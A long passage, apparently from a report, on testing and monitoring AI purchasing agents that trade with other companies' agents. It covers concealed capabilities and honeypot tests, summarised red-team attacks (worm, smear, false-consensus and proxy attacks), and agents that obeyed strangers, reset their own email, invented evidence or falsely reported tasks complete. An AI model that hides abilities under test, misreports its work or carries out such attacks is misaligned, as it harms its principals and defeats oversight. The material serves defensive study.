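Trained adversaries can reveal failures that neither a person nor a language model would think to describe. The library could store each one with the name of the agent it was trained to defeat, its success rate and the search budget. However, each adversary specialises in a single target. The cyclic adversary rarely beat Leela Zero, for example, so an agent may withstand a stored adversary only because it differs from the original target. Stored adversaries are most useful for checking whether an old flaw has returned and as starting points for new attacks.

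Agents contributed by vendors can contain mistakes that nobody designed, along with the instructions and tools that companies really use. But the contributors are a biased sample. A fraudster will not submit the agent that collects deposits, and an honest vendor may submit a carefully configured version instead of the one its customers run. A contributed agent also goes out of date when the vendor updates the original.

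Combining the four sources helps because they miss different problems. A tester can check this by withholding one source at a time from the developers. If the developers improve the purchasing agent using personas and generated sellers, and it then fails with most of the stored adversaries, the first two sources did not prepare it for the third.

### Shared environments

A library supplies partners one test at a time, whereas a shared environment lets several organisations run their own agents together. Reid and colleagues propose that companies trading under common rules make this joint testing compulsory. The marketplace or another shared body would provide a sandbox, meaning a copy of the market cut off from real money and customers, and would share the results with the participants. Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately compromising one agent to see how far the damage spreads.

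For the bracket market, the forty contracted suppliers and the manufacturer could run their agents through a simulated year of orders. Reid and colleagues consider long tests between parties with genuinely different interests essential, because deceptive bargaining and tacit collusion arise only when the agents' principals want different things. They describe building a standing environment for such tests as an open problem.

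ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, is building an environment open to anyone. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) describes two kinds of test. A benchmark scores one agent on one capability without live partners, and anyone can download it. A challenge is a live session in which each agent has a task and a set of security policies, such as not leaking certain data. Ordinary entrants try to complete their tasks within these policies, while red teams earn points only by making another agent break its policies. ARIA also plans to enter a baseline agent and a baseline red team.

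The plan scores each agent separately on usefulness and security. The provisional prizes are £250,000 each quarter and £1 million each season. ARIA can add or retire challenges every quarter. It does not promise to equalise entrants' computing budgets, so a high rank may partly reflect spending.

The March 2026 timetable put the first public version between July and September and the full launch in October. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the programme's website, now gives early 2027. It describes a physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Tests there should be more realistic than a text simulation, but there are no results yet.

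### The concealed-capability limit

An agent can behave honestly in a shared environment and cheat after release. Reid and colleagues call this the concealed-capability evaluation limit. A single example shows that an agent has an ability, but no practical number of tests can rule that ability out if the agent or its owner has a reason to hide it.

Suppose a seller's agent honours every order below €50,000 and keeps the deposit on anything larger. The bracket order is worth €10,000, so the agent would have a perfect record after 300 or even 3,000 simulated orders. The rule of three does not help, because every run tests the agent under conditions in which it is honest. An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone intending to deceive. A seller might use different instructions in the sandbox because no real stock is at stake, or its agent might bargain harder once it has access to live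 prices.

Reid and colleagues describe a partial check that they call a honeypot evaluation. The tester tells the agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that it is in production or unmonitored, and keeps everything else the same. If the agent's behaviour changes, the tester has found a problem, but unchanged behaviour may only mean that the agent didn't believe what it was told. Testers could use the method on both contributed sellers and the purchasing agent.

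This limit mainly affects conclusions about the partner. If the tester builds a seller that always keeps the deposit, the seller has no hidden intention to discover, and the test shows how the purchasing agent responds to that behaviour. Reid and colleagues recommend testing against a capable adversary when a partner's intentions can't be verified. A contributed agent behaving well in the sandbox is therefore a poor reason to remove deceptive sellers from the library.

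### Precedents in driving and electricity

Regulators already test some products individually under the same conditions. Passing the cut-in test in UN Regulation 157 shows that a lane-keeping system can handle the scripted manoeuvres, but it doesn't show that two approved systems interact safely.

Grid-connection standards for small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, specify more of the product's own behaviour. Li and colleagues give the examples of voltage regulation and *anti-islanding*, which means that a generator stops feeding a section of the grid that has lost its main supply. Testers check each generator separately against a standard set of grid conditions. Li and colleagues describe the approach as effective in practice, but the requirements come from engineering analysis and known operating limits, with no formal guarantee that the connected system will be safe. For example,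 if every generator switched off at the same voltage, each could pass its own test and thousands could still disconnect at once.

The grid is easier to test for because other generators affect a solar panel mainly through a few measurable quantities, such as voltage and frequency. A laboratory can reproduce these without knowing who owns the other generators. Sellers can affect the purchasing agent through any sentence they write, so no library can cover their behaviour as fully. A library could still follow the grid standard in specifying a required response to each condition. For instance, it could require the agent to stop all payments after a seller changes its bank details without confirmation.

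### Objections and replies

**Developers will train their agents against the library.** There were signs in both the Concordia and MINDGAMES contests that agents had become fitted to the partners they practised with. Some of this training is welcome, since an agent that has learned to resist eighty deceptive sellers is probably safer than one that has met none. But the operator needs to test agents against the partners hidden from developers to estimate how they will do with strangers.

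Repeated attempts can still weaken the hidden test. Suppose an agent fails with 5% of sellers, and to pass it must have no failures with 40 hidden sellers. It has a 13% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the vendor submits ten equally flawed versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. Replacing the hidden sellers each time does not solve this, so the operator has to either limit the number of attempts or publish that number with the result.

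**Published adversaries help attackers.** This concern is serious because each stored adversary is a working attack that people can copy, as they did with the cyclic strategy in Go. ARIA argues for "Security by Scrutiny", saying that tools that have never faced adversaries will not be robust. A library's operator can weigh both points when deciding what to publish. A fraudster would learn almost nothing from a begging persona, so it can be public from the start. The operator could keep an effective trained adversary hidden and warn the affected vendors first. Even after a repair, the adversary may be a useful starting point for another attack, as happened with KataGo.

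Existing projects also limit what they share. *Adaptive Adversaries* released its baseline attackers but not the software participants wrote. ARIA intends to publish transcripts "at some point" and lists the theft of entrants' strategies among the threats to its arena.

Nobody can measure how well a library covers the partners an agent might meet. PopGen's diversity score measures how much the partners in a population differ from one another, but it can't detect missing partners. Two sellers with very different descriptions may test the same weakness, and changing one sentence in a description may be enough to test a different one.

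A tester can estimate whether more partners from the same source would reveal new kinds of failure. Suppose a library has caused 60 failures of 15 kinds, and 6 of those kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for unseen categories, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at about 6/60, or 10%. If the estimate falls to 1%, the tester should look for a different source of partners, since the current one has little left to reveal. The library may still cover much less than 99% of what sellers might do, because the estimate applies only to further partners drawn in the same way.

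**Vendors will withhold their best agents.** A rival that can run thousands of negotiations with a seller's agent could learn the lowest price it will accept. The library's operator can reduce this risk by letting vendors keep their agents on their own servers and limiting each tester to a few negotiations. But a vendor could then change its agent without testers knowing, and the limit would prevent anyone from training an adversary against it. Prizes may attract independent teams, but a few hundred thousand pounds is a weak incentive for a company whose agent earns far more.

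Marketplace rules could require members to submit the agents they deploy, and the operator could compare the agents' behaviour in tests with their trading records. Nobody can impose this in an open market, so the sellers in the library would probably be weaker than the best ones in use. A failure with one of these weaker sellers would still matter, and may well be easy to exploit.

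## Testing against partners more capable than any that exist

Customers may still be running the purchasing agent two years after its vendor tested it. Meanwhile, sellers can upgrade the models behind their own agents. The personas, generated sellers and contributed agents in a library run on today's models, so testing against them doesn't show how the agent would fare with a seller whose model is a generation or two ahead.

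An adversary trained against the agent can partly substitute for a more capable partner, because it makes up for modest ability with thousands of attempts at the same target. The adversaries that beat the Go program KataGo, for example, did not play Go well. But a more capable partner might notice a different weakness in its first conversation with the agent.

What the seller is better at also matters. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as uneven. Agents have improved fastest in software engineering, where a program can check the result, and struggle most in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to. A program can also check a price, which Liu and colleagues relied on to train a 30-billion-parameter model to bargain. As the buyer against a GPT-5.4 seller it had not encountered before, this model averaged a reward of 0.41. In the same role, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.18 and Kimi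 K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, averaged 0.11. A tester who judged partners by size or general ability would have badly underrated the trained model.

### How much a stronger partner gains

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. To measure the cost of using a weaker model, the researchers compared prices across seven pairings, using 39 cases that ended in a deal in all seven. The baseline was the average price when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides.

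| Weaker model | Overpays as buyer, facing DeepSeek-R1 | Receives less as seller, facing DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The last column shows lost revenue, and lost profit would be a larger share because the seller's costs stay the same. If a bracket costs €1.20 to make and its price falls by 14% from €1.90, the seller's profit falls by 38%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes probably dominate these percentages.

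Buyers appear to lose little, but the seller's model influenced the price more than the buyer's model did, and a purchasing agent's developers control only the buyer. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Buyers lost more in a real market, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents ran the market four times without consulting the employees. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences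 were 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20.

The participants didn't notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A manufacturer could similarly remain satisfied with an agent that has become less capable than its sellers. However, the two models belonged to the same generation, the participants were colleagues, and the researchers had not made the market especially competitive.

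*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) compared more than 30 models in over 5,000 negotiation games, measuring capability partly by a public rating based on people's votes between models' answers. More capable agents created more total value but also took more from weaker ones, and the change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. It is less clear which kinds of negotiation protect the weaker side. The conference version found that treaty bargaining withstood capability gaps better than dividing items or funding shared projects, but the 2026 thesis version of the same title reports the strongest signs of exploitation in item division and diplomatic accords.

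*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as threats, collusion, manipulation or false claims. More capable models did not target weaker ones more often, and a model's performance did not predict how often it sent such emails. An agent's odds of sending one were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low.

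These results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. A seller can bargain well without lying, so a test that measures only deception could miss much of what a stronger partner gains.

Upgrading the agent being tested can help it handle unreliable partners. In Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, a model made decisions using information from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But the liar followed a script, so the experiment does not show whether newer models would also resist more capable liars.

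### Giving a current partner extra advantages

A tester can try to imitate a future seller by giving a current seller more time, more attempts or more knowledge. This assumes that a stronger model would behave like a weaker one with these advantages.

Researchers have tried giving agents more time to think, but Zhang and colleagues found that more computation during a negotiation did not reliably improve an agent's result. In Liu and colleagues' main test, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer only from 0.35 to 0.40, about half of what the trained buyer earned. Giving a seller more time to think is thus a poor substitute for training it to bargain.

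Extra attempts can reveal tactics that a current seller uses only occasionally. A tactic that works in one of every 200 independent conversations, on average, has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. But more attempts will not reveal a tactic that the current model never produces.

Giving the test partner extra knowledge seems the most promising way to imitate a more capable one, since a more capable seller should be better at working out what the buyer wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge improves a negotiator's result. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. The study scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal contract. It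 ran 100 trials in each condition and varied who received a ranked summary of the other side's preferences.

| Who received the summary | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the summary, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of the gain expected from a skilled negotiator. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the information. Informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy by the middle of a negotiation. But when agents conceded something the partner wanted, they usually got nothing they valued in return. The final price depended much more on the first offer than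 on how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer did not make the agreements more efficient.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in 13 models. All of them captured less of the available value when the partner's behaviour gave useful clues. Grok 4.20 judged most accurately what kind of partner it faced, but its bargaining results were average.

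A single number seems easier to exploit than a list of preferences. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier that could see the purchaser's maximum budget took advantage of it. Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers revealed their budget when sellers asked for it, then paid more than the retail price.

A tester could therefore give the seller the purchasing agent's reserve price and full instructions. If the agent fails, the developers have found a real weakness. If it passes, that may only be because the seller failed to use this information, so the tester should first check that the same information helps the seller against a weaker buyer.

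### Testing an old release against today's partners

Developers cannot test with future sellers, but they can test an older agent with today's sellers, treating them as that agent's future partners. Suppose the vendor released a version of the purchasing agent 18 months ago and kept the agent, its test report and its test sellers. The vendor would first repeat some of the original tests to confirm that the archived agent still behaves as it did, then run it with current sellers and compare the results with the original report.

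If the report's predicted failure rate was at most 2% and the agent fails with 9% of current sellers, the estimate was too low by a factor of at least 4.5. The vendor could apply that factor to the new version's test results, but a single comparison is weak evidence. Comparing predicted and actual failure rates for several past releases would show whether the error is stable and which kinds of test best predicted later failures.

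This method assumes that the next change in sellers will resemble the last one. It also requires old models that still run, and a vendor that rents its model from another company may not have them. The prediction check seems to have been suggested but not yet tried for trading agents. Zhu and colleagues paired the older GPT-3.5 with the newer DeepSeek-R1, but they did not compare the outcome with a prediction based on an earlier test of GPT-3.5.

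### Extrapolating across generations

A developer with results for several generations of sellers can fit a trend and extend it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tried this in a related setting, testing more than 600 pairs of language models in which one, the attacker, attempted to make the other, the target, break its safety rules. For each target, the paper converted the attacker's success rate p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a straight line against the gap in general capability between attacker and target. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages.

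On such a curve, a failure rate that is low today can rise quickly. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of failure rise by 1.5 with each generation of sellers. An agent that now fails in 1% of negotiations would fail in about 4% with the next generation, 17% with the second and 48% with the third.

The curve for one family of models predicted results for several unfamiliar targets well, but four early Llama models were much more robust than the general trend suggested. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with a general knowledge test, which would not have identified Liu and colleagues' small trained buyer as a strong negotiator. That buyer's deal rate fell to its lowest point between training steps 12 and 20 and later recovered to about 90%. Extending the early trend would have led to the prediction that the buyer would hardly ever close a deal.

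A second invented example shows how a new tactic can make a forecast wrong. A tester has the purchasing agent place €10,000 orders for brackets with four generations of sellers and records the average loss. The loss is the amount overpaid, or the whole payment if no brackets arrive.

| Seller generation | Average loss per order | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | Overpayment |
| 2 | €150 | Overpayment |
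| 3 | €225 | Overpayment |
| 4 | €338 | Overpayment |
| 5, forecast | €506 | Overpayment |
| 5, actual | €1,266 | Overpayment and false escrow notices |

The loss grows by half with each generation, so the tester forecasts €506 for the fifth. But some fifth-generation sellers invent an escrow service and send a notice that it will hold the money until delivery. The agent believes them and loses the full €10,000 in 8% of orders. In the other 92%, the loss is €506 as forecast, so the average loss is 0.92 × €506 + 0.08 × €10,000, or about €1,266.

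The curve fitted all four earlier generations perfectly, but none of their sellers had used this tactic. More orders with the same sellers would have made the overpayment forecast more precise without revealing the fraud. If one fourth-generation seller in 300 had used the tactic successfully, the average would have risen by only about €33, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. A tester should therefore track each cause of loss separately and investigate even a single case of a new one.

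### Limits that do not depend on the partner's skill

An external spending cap is the only substitute that does not require predicting how sellers will behave. In the example, it limits the loss on each order to €10,000, however convincing the escrow notice is. Developers already use such limits.

The cap is only as secure as the payment service that enforces it, and more capable agents may be able to break into that service. When Anthropic had 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview work together on 15 open-source software projects, they found 266 vulnerabilities. A swarm running Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, found 41. Developers should therefore retest the software that enforces a limit as attackers improve, even if the limit stays the same.

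Controls that rely on how current models behave are less durable. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties that future models may not have. For example, a filter that recognises fraud by its clumsy wording will stop working once sellers write better.

### Retest dates and expiring approvals

Since no substitute reliably predicts how the agent will perform with future sellers, an approval should have an end date. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls the age and continued validity of test results "evidence freshness" and notes that a claim made at release can become outdated without the system failing any release test. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends that a compliance claim name the tested model endpoint and the date, because a provider can replace the model without notice. For the purchasing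 agent, the claim should also name the generation of sellers used in the test.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example of a coding agent whose safety claim lasts three months and applies to one combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but not merge it until it has passed the evaluation again. Similarly, once a purchasing agent's approval lapses, it could draft orders for a person to approve. But this trigger covers only changes to the agent itself, and sellers can improve while the purchasing agent stays the same. The release of a major new model, or a sudden rise in sellers' success, should also prompt a retest.

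Deciding how long an approval should last is harder. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises reviewers to ask developers to justify the period, and says a safety case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) adds that evidence loses its value at different rates for different systems, so one period will not suit them all.

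*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a formula for this. If R is the robustness score at certification and t is the time since then, the effective score is

R_eff = R e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate of decay. With a score of 0.90, a decay rate of 0.1 per month and a minimum of 0.70, approval would expire after about two and a half months. The proposal also includes random audits, which become more likely the longer an agent goes without one. It describes the decay as slow at first and then accelerating, but this curve falls fastest at the start. Real decay may also come in jumps, when many sellers adopt a new model at once.

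The formula is only a proposal, and λ still needs a measured value, which tests of old releases could supply. If past versions' failure rates doubled about every six months, an agent that fails in 1% of deals today would reach a 4% limit in a year. A retest after six months would leave some margin for error. Vendors will object to the cost, but a retest can limit it by reusing the existing scenarios and concentrating on new sellers.

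An expired approval also doesn't cancel commitments the agent has already made. If a purchasing agent signed a three-year supply contract on bad terms, the manufacturer is still bound by it after the agent stops trading. In the coding example, a confirmed failure triggers an audit of every shipped product that contains the agent's work. The manufacturer would need to review open contracts in the same way. It could limit the problem by not letting the agent sign contracts that outlast its approval.

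## Monitoring the population of agents after release

Somebody has to notice that sellers have become more successful before a developer can retest its purchasing agent in response. The developer had to guess before release which sellers the agent would meet, but afterwards it can count the honest and dishonest ones, as far as it can tell them apart. Real use also reveals changes that build up over months and effects that need more agents than a test can include, such as thousands of buyers reacting to one price cut.

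### How a release makes its own test out of date

As the example of agent A showed, an agent fails more often when manipulative sellers become more common, even if it treats each kind of seller exactly as it did in the test. Releasing the agent can cause this change, because sellers who use a trick that works on the agent earn more, and others copy them. If the agent sells well, it also shares the market with more copies of itself than it did in the test.

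The agent may also change. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents, keeps an agent's instructions and memory in text files that the agent can edit. After a few months, such an agent may differ from the one that passed the test, even if its vendor has never updated it.

### Moltbook and the difficulty of counting agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, provides the largest public record of agents with different owners meeting one another. The security company Wiz found on 31 January that anyone could read and change the site's database, as it reports in *Hacking Moltbook*. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. A simple program could register agents without limit, and people could post as agents because the site did not check whether a poster was an AI.

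*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a later, higher homepage count of more than 2.8 million agents. Dividing this total by the 17,000 owners would give a meaningless ratio, because the owner figure goes with the January count.

Far fewer agents were active than were registered. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) selected 30,076 agents that appeared to run as autonomous processes and wrote enough to measure. Only 7,646 of them were active in two or more calendar weeks. The studies used different criteria, but counting registrations could overstate the lasting population many times over.

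It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), human-written files set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and people got around the site's verification to run spam and prompt-injection campaigns. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone cannot separate human prompting from agent autonomy. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, found slightly more activity between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, probably because of the operators' time zones.

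The site still offers evidence that agents' behaviour changes in use. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of each community. But outsiders could edit posts until Wiz helped close the last security gaps on 1 February, so the earliest posts in the record may not be what the agents wrote. Behaviour on a discussion site is also weak evidence of how agents negotiate and pay.

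### Agents with real tools

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a shared chat server, storage and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February, twenty researchers used the agents normally and tried to break them.

In the first of the 16 cases, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a password secret, then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. It proposed a "nuclear" option, resetting its email set-up, and did so after the person approved twice. The agent lost access to its mail and did not verify that the secret was gone.

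The other cases varied widely:

- **Failures with people:** agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information, accepted a false owner, repeated actions in a loop and used up resources until services failed.
- **Dealings between agents:** agents shared useful knowledge, but they also passed on unsafe practices and spread a libel.
- **Attacks that failed:** agents recognised a malicious broadcast, refused to help fake an email, declined to edit data files directly, rejected manipulation, and coordinated their response to a suspicious request for their configuration files.

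These cases show that the failures can happen, but the researchers did not try to estimate how often. Shapira and colleagues also departed from OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people contact an agent directly. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed until a software upgrade on 10 February.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) studied more than 100 agents that had been active for weeks on an internal platform. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Each worked for a person and could post on a forum, send private messages, make payments and trade. The researchers carried out four attacks using ordinary messages.

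| Attack | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Asked one agent for its principal's wallet data and told it to forward the request | All six agents in the test group complied, and the message circulated for over 12 minutes |
| Smear | Persuaded one agent to accuse another falsely, and a few more to support the claim | 42 agents wrote 299 comments, some with invented evidence |
| False consensus | Used three fake auditors who vouched for one another | Many agents complied, and one summarised its private conversations with five partners |
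| Proxy | Told one agent to act as another's "onboarding buddy" | The target disclosed a medical schedule and other personal data, which the proxy passed on |

None of these failures would appear in a test of a single agent. Field observation was most useful for discovering them, since a vendor that knows about them can now reproduce them with a small group of agents.

The attacks also changed the population. In response to the discussion they caused, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto, which became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. If the researchers had repeated an attack at that point, a lower success rate would have been partly due to their own earlier tests. The study reports examples, mostly without success rates, and the platform was a sandbox with no real outside sellers.

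### Measurements of tools and registries

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured what agents can do rather than whom they meet. It found 177,436 public MCP tools on 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model classified each tool by whether it lets an agent read data, reason about it or act on something outside. Fourteen experts checked samples of 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the labels.

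Among the 3,854 servers with monthly download data, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Developers of a purchasing agent could take this as a sign that more of its partners will be able to move money themselves.

A download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. Stein's data include fresh installations but not cached copies or many remotely hosted servers, and each server download is counted as one use of every tool on it. Downloads also do not show what agents do with general-purpose tools, whose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, since an agent can use a browser tool to read the news or to order brackets.

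The most detailed study of a registry examines ERC-8004, a scheme that records agents' identities and reviews on public blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the scheme's launch in January until 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3%, 4% and 15% on the three chains, respectively, had a valid registration file and at least one service address.

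The reviews were even less reliable. The scheme bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, showed signs of being coordinated false identities. Posting a fake review typically cost about 0.3 to 5.5 US cents. When Xiong and colleagues removed the suspicious reviews, 16% of the rated agents on one chain and 78% and 87% on the other two had no valid reviews left.

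For A2A, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues counted public agent cards, which do not show whether anyone uses the agents. There seems to be no published study of live A2A traffic between companies, so little is known about the sellers a purchasing agent would meet there.

### What a monitoring system would need

Monitoring the bracket market would start with *agent identity*, a record that links each agent to an accountable company and to its vendor, model and version. A marketplace could keep this record for its members. In an open market, registries contain whatever people choose to enter. If one company runs 88 agents under separate names, a monitor may treat their 88 reports as independent. The marketplace can reduce this problem by verifying each company once and grouping all its agents.

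A permanent identifier reduces the manufacturer's privacy, because sellers could share information about its orders and work out how urgently it needs brackets. The marketplace could give the purchasing agent a different identifier for each seller and keep the list that links those identifiers. The sellers would then learn less, but the marketplace would know everybody's trading partners.

The next requirement is a *signed log*. Each message includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and both the sender and the recipient sign it. If the seller later changes the delivery date in its copy of a quotation, the fingerprint no longer matches the one that both companies signed. Each company keeps its own log, so an investigator can compare the two. Kang and Diponegoro found that A2A does not require such a log.

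A valid signature shows who sent a message, but the message can still be false. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. Evidence of payment should therefore come from the payment service, and evidence of delivery from the warehouse. Two colluding companies can also sign a false history.

Logs of separate conversations can miss an attack that passes through several agents. In Microsoft's proxy attack, the intermediary wrote its own request to the target, and that request contained no trace of the attacker. To follow such a chain, the agents' software would have to attach an identifier to each incoming message and copy that identifier to every resulting action, including any new messages. Microsoft Research recommends tracing activity across agents and recording where information came from, but companies would have to agree to support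 this.

Sharing full logs would expose reserve prices and technical drawings. Companies could instead share only a fingerprint of each message and reveal the messages if there is a dispute. But an outsider could discover a short message, such as a price, by calculating the fingerprint of every plausible price until one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each message before calculating its fingerprint.

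*Shared incident reports* would let one manufacturer learn from another's loss. A useful report describes the seller's tactic, the versions of both agents, the loss and the relevant part of the log. The deployer usually has this information but may not want to share it unless the law or the marketplace's rules require a report. It may also never notice the loss. In Anthropic's market, for example, employees rated the weaker agent's deals as fair as the stronger agent's.

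A count of reports means little without the number of deals. Twelve reports of false escrow notices would be alarming after 1,000 deals but much less so after a million. Reports can also be malicious. In Microsoft's smear attack, other agents invented evidence against the target, so the number of accusers did not show whether the accusation was true. The organisation that collects reports should ask for signed logs and count affected companies instead of agents. It can remove names and prices before sharing a report, though in a small market the remaining details may still identify the manufacturer.

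An *interaction graph* combines records from many companies. Each agent is a point, and a line joins two agents that have dealt with each other, labelled with when and how often they did. A worm would appear as a chain of contacts in quick succession, and a group of fake reviewers would appear as a cluster whose members mostly rate the same agents. A marketplace or message-routing service could draw this graph for its own traffic, but in an open market nobody has all the data.

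The message graph can miss coordination that needs no contact. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents matched one another's prices by reading public listings, so a graph of messages would have shown no link between them. A monitor for price collusion therefore needs price data as well. The graph is also sensitive even without message contents, because competitors could use it to learn who supplies whom and when orders increase.

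### Alarm thresholds and circuit breakers

Somebody must decide which changes are large enough to act on. Suppose fifty manufacturers use the purchasing agent for a total of 1,000 deals a week, and testing suggested a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, about ten deals a week would fail. If failures are independent, an alarm that goes off at 20 failures in a week will do so by chance in about 0.35% of weeks. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the alarm has a 53% chance of going off in any given week and a 78% chance of going off within two weeks.

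A manufacturer with only 20 deals a week would see one failure every five weeks at the old rate and one every two and a half weeks at the new one. It would need months to notice the difference, which is the main argument for sharing data. However, sharing leads to more false alarms if the operator watches many measures. With 100 independent measures and the same threshold, one alarm will go off by chance about every three weeks. Failures may also come in clusters, for example when one fraudster contacts many manufacturers on the same day, which makes chance alarms more common.

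Monitoring is also difficult because real attacks are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false warnings. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of the 310 public agent cards they had found. GPT-5.5, which agreed most closely with the human labels, flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the 282 benign ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings were correct. If only one card in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct at the same error rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 bad cards but also 46% of the benign ones.

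An alarm can trigger a circuit breaker, which could limit one agent or a whole market. Microsoft Research recommends limits on message rates and on how many times agents can forward a message, and quarantine when something seems to be spreading. Its worm stopped only when the agents reached their action limits, after the message had used more than 100 model calls at the victims' expense. A limit of three forwards would have stopped the worm earlier, but not the proxy attack, which needed only one intermediary.

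An attacker can also exploit a circuit breaker. On Microsoft's platform, agents with low reputation scores lost access to some tools, so a smear campaign could disable an honest competitor. In the bracket market, the operator could pause only new deposits and let existing deliveries continue while a person checks the evidence. Reid and colleagues point out that the governance tier determines which controls are available and who can use them. A marketplace can suspend a member, but in an open market the manufacturer can do little more than stop its own agent.

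### From an incident to a better test

Suppose the monitor finds sellers who send false escrow notices. The vendor can build a test partner that uses the same tactic and replies to whatever the purchasing agent writes. It first checks that the released version of the agent fails with this partner, since otherwise the copy has missed something important. It then creates variants with different wording, amounts and timing, and an independent tester keeps some of them as held-out partners.

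The monitor's counts can also update the prior, the assumed probability of meeting each kind of seller. If the old estimate is worth a_k deals with sellers of kind k, and the monitor observes n_k more, the new estimate is

β(k) = (a_k + n_k) / Σ_j (a_j + n_j).

The earlier comparison of agents A, B and C assumed that 90% of sellers were honest, 9% bargained hard and 1% were manipulative. We can give this assumption the same weight as 100 observed deals. If the next 300 deals involve 180 honest sellers, 20 hard bargainers and 100 manipulative sellers, the estimated shares become 67.5%, 7.25% and 25.25%. Agent A's average score then falls from 86.5 to 67.6 and agent C's from 81.3 to 68.6, so C becomes the better choice.

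This estimate is still too optimistic if the market really has changed, because a third of the recent sellers were manipulative. The vendor can give old deals less weight, though this makes the estimate noisier. It should also have people examine a random sample of deals that appeared successful. If the agent records every seller it trusts as honest, the most skilful manipulators will make the market look safer than it is.

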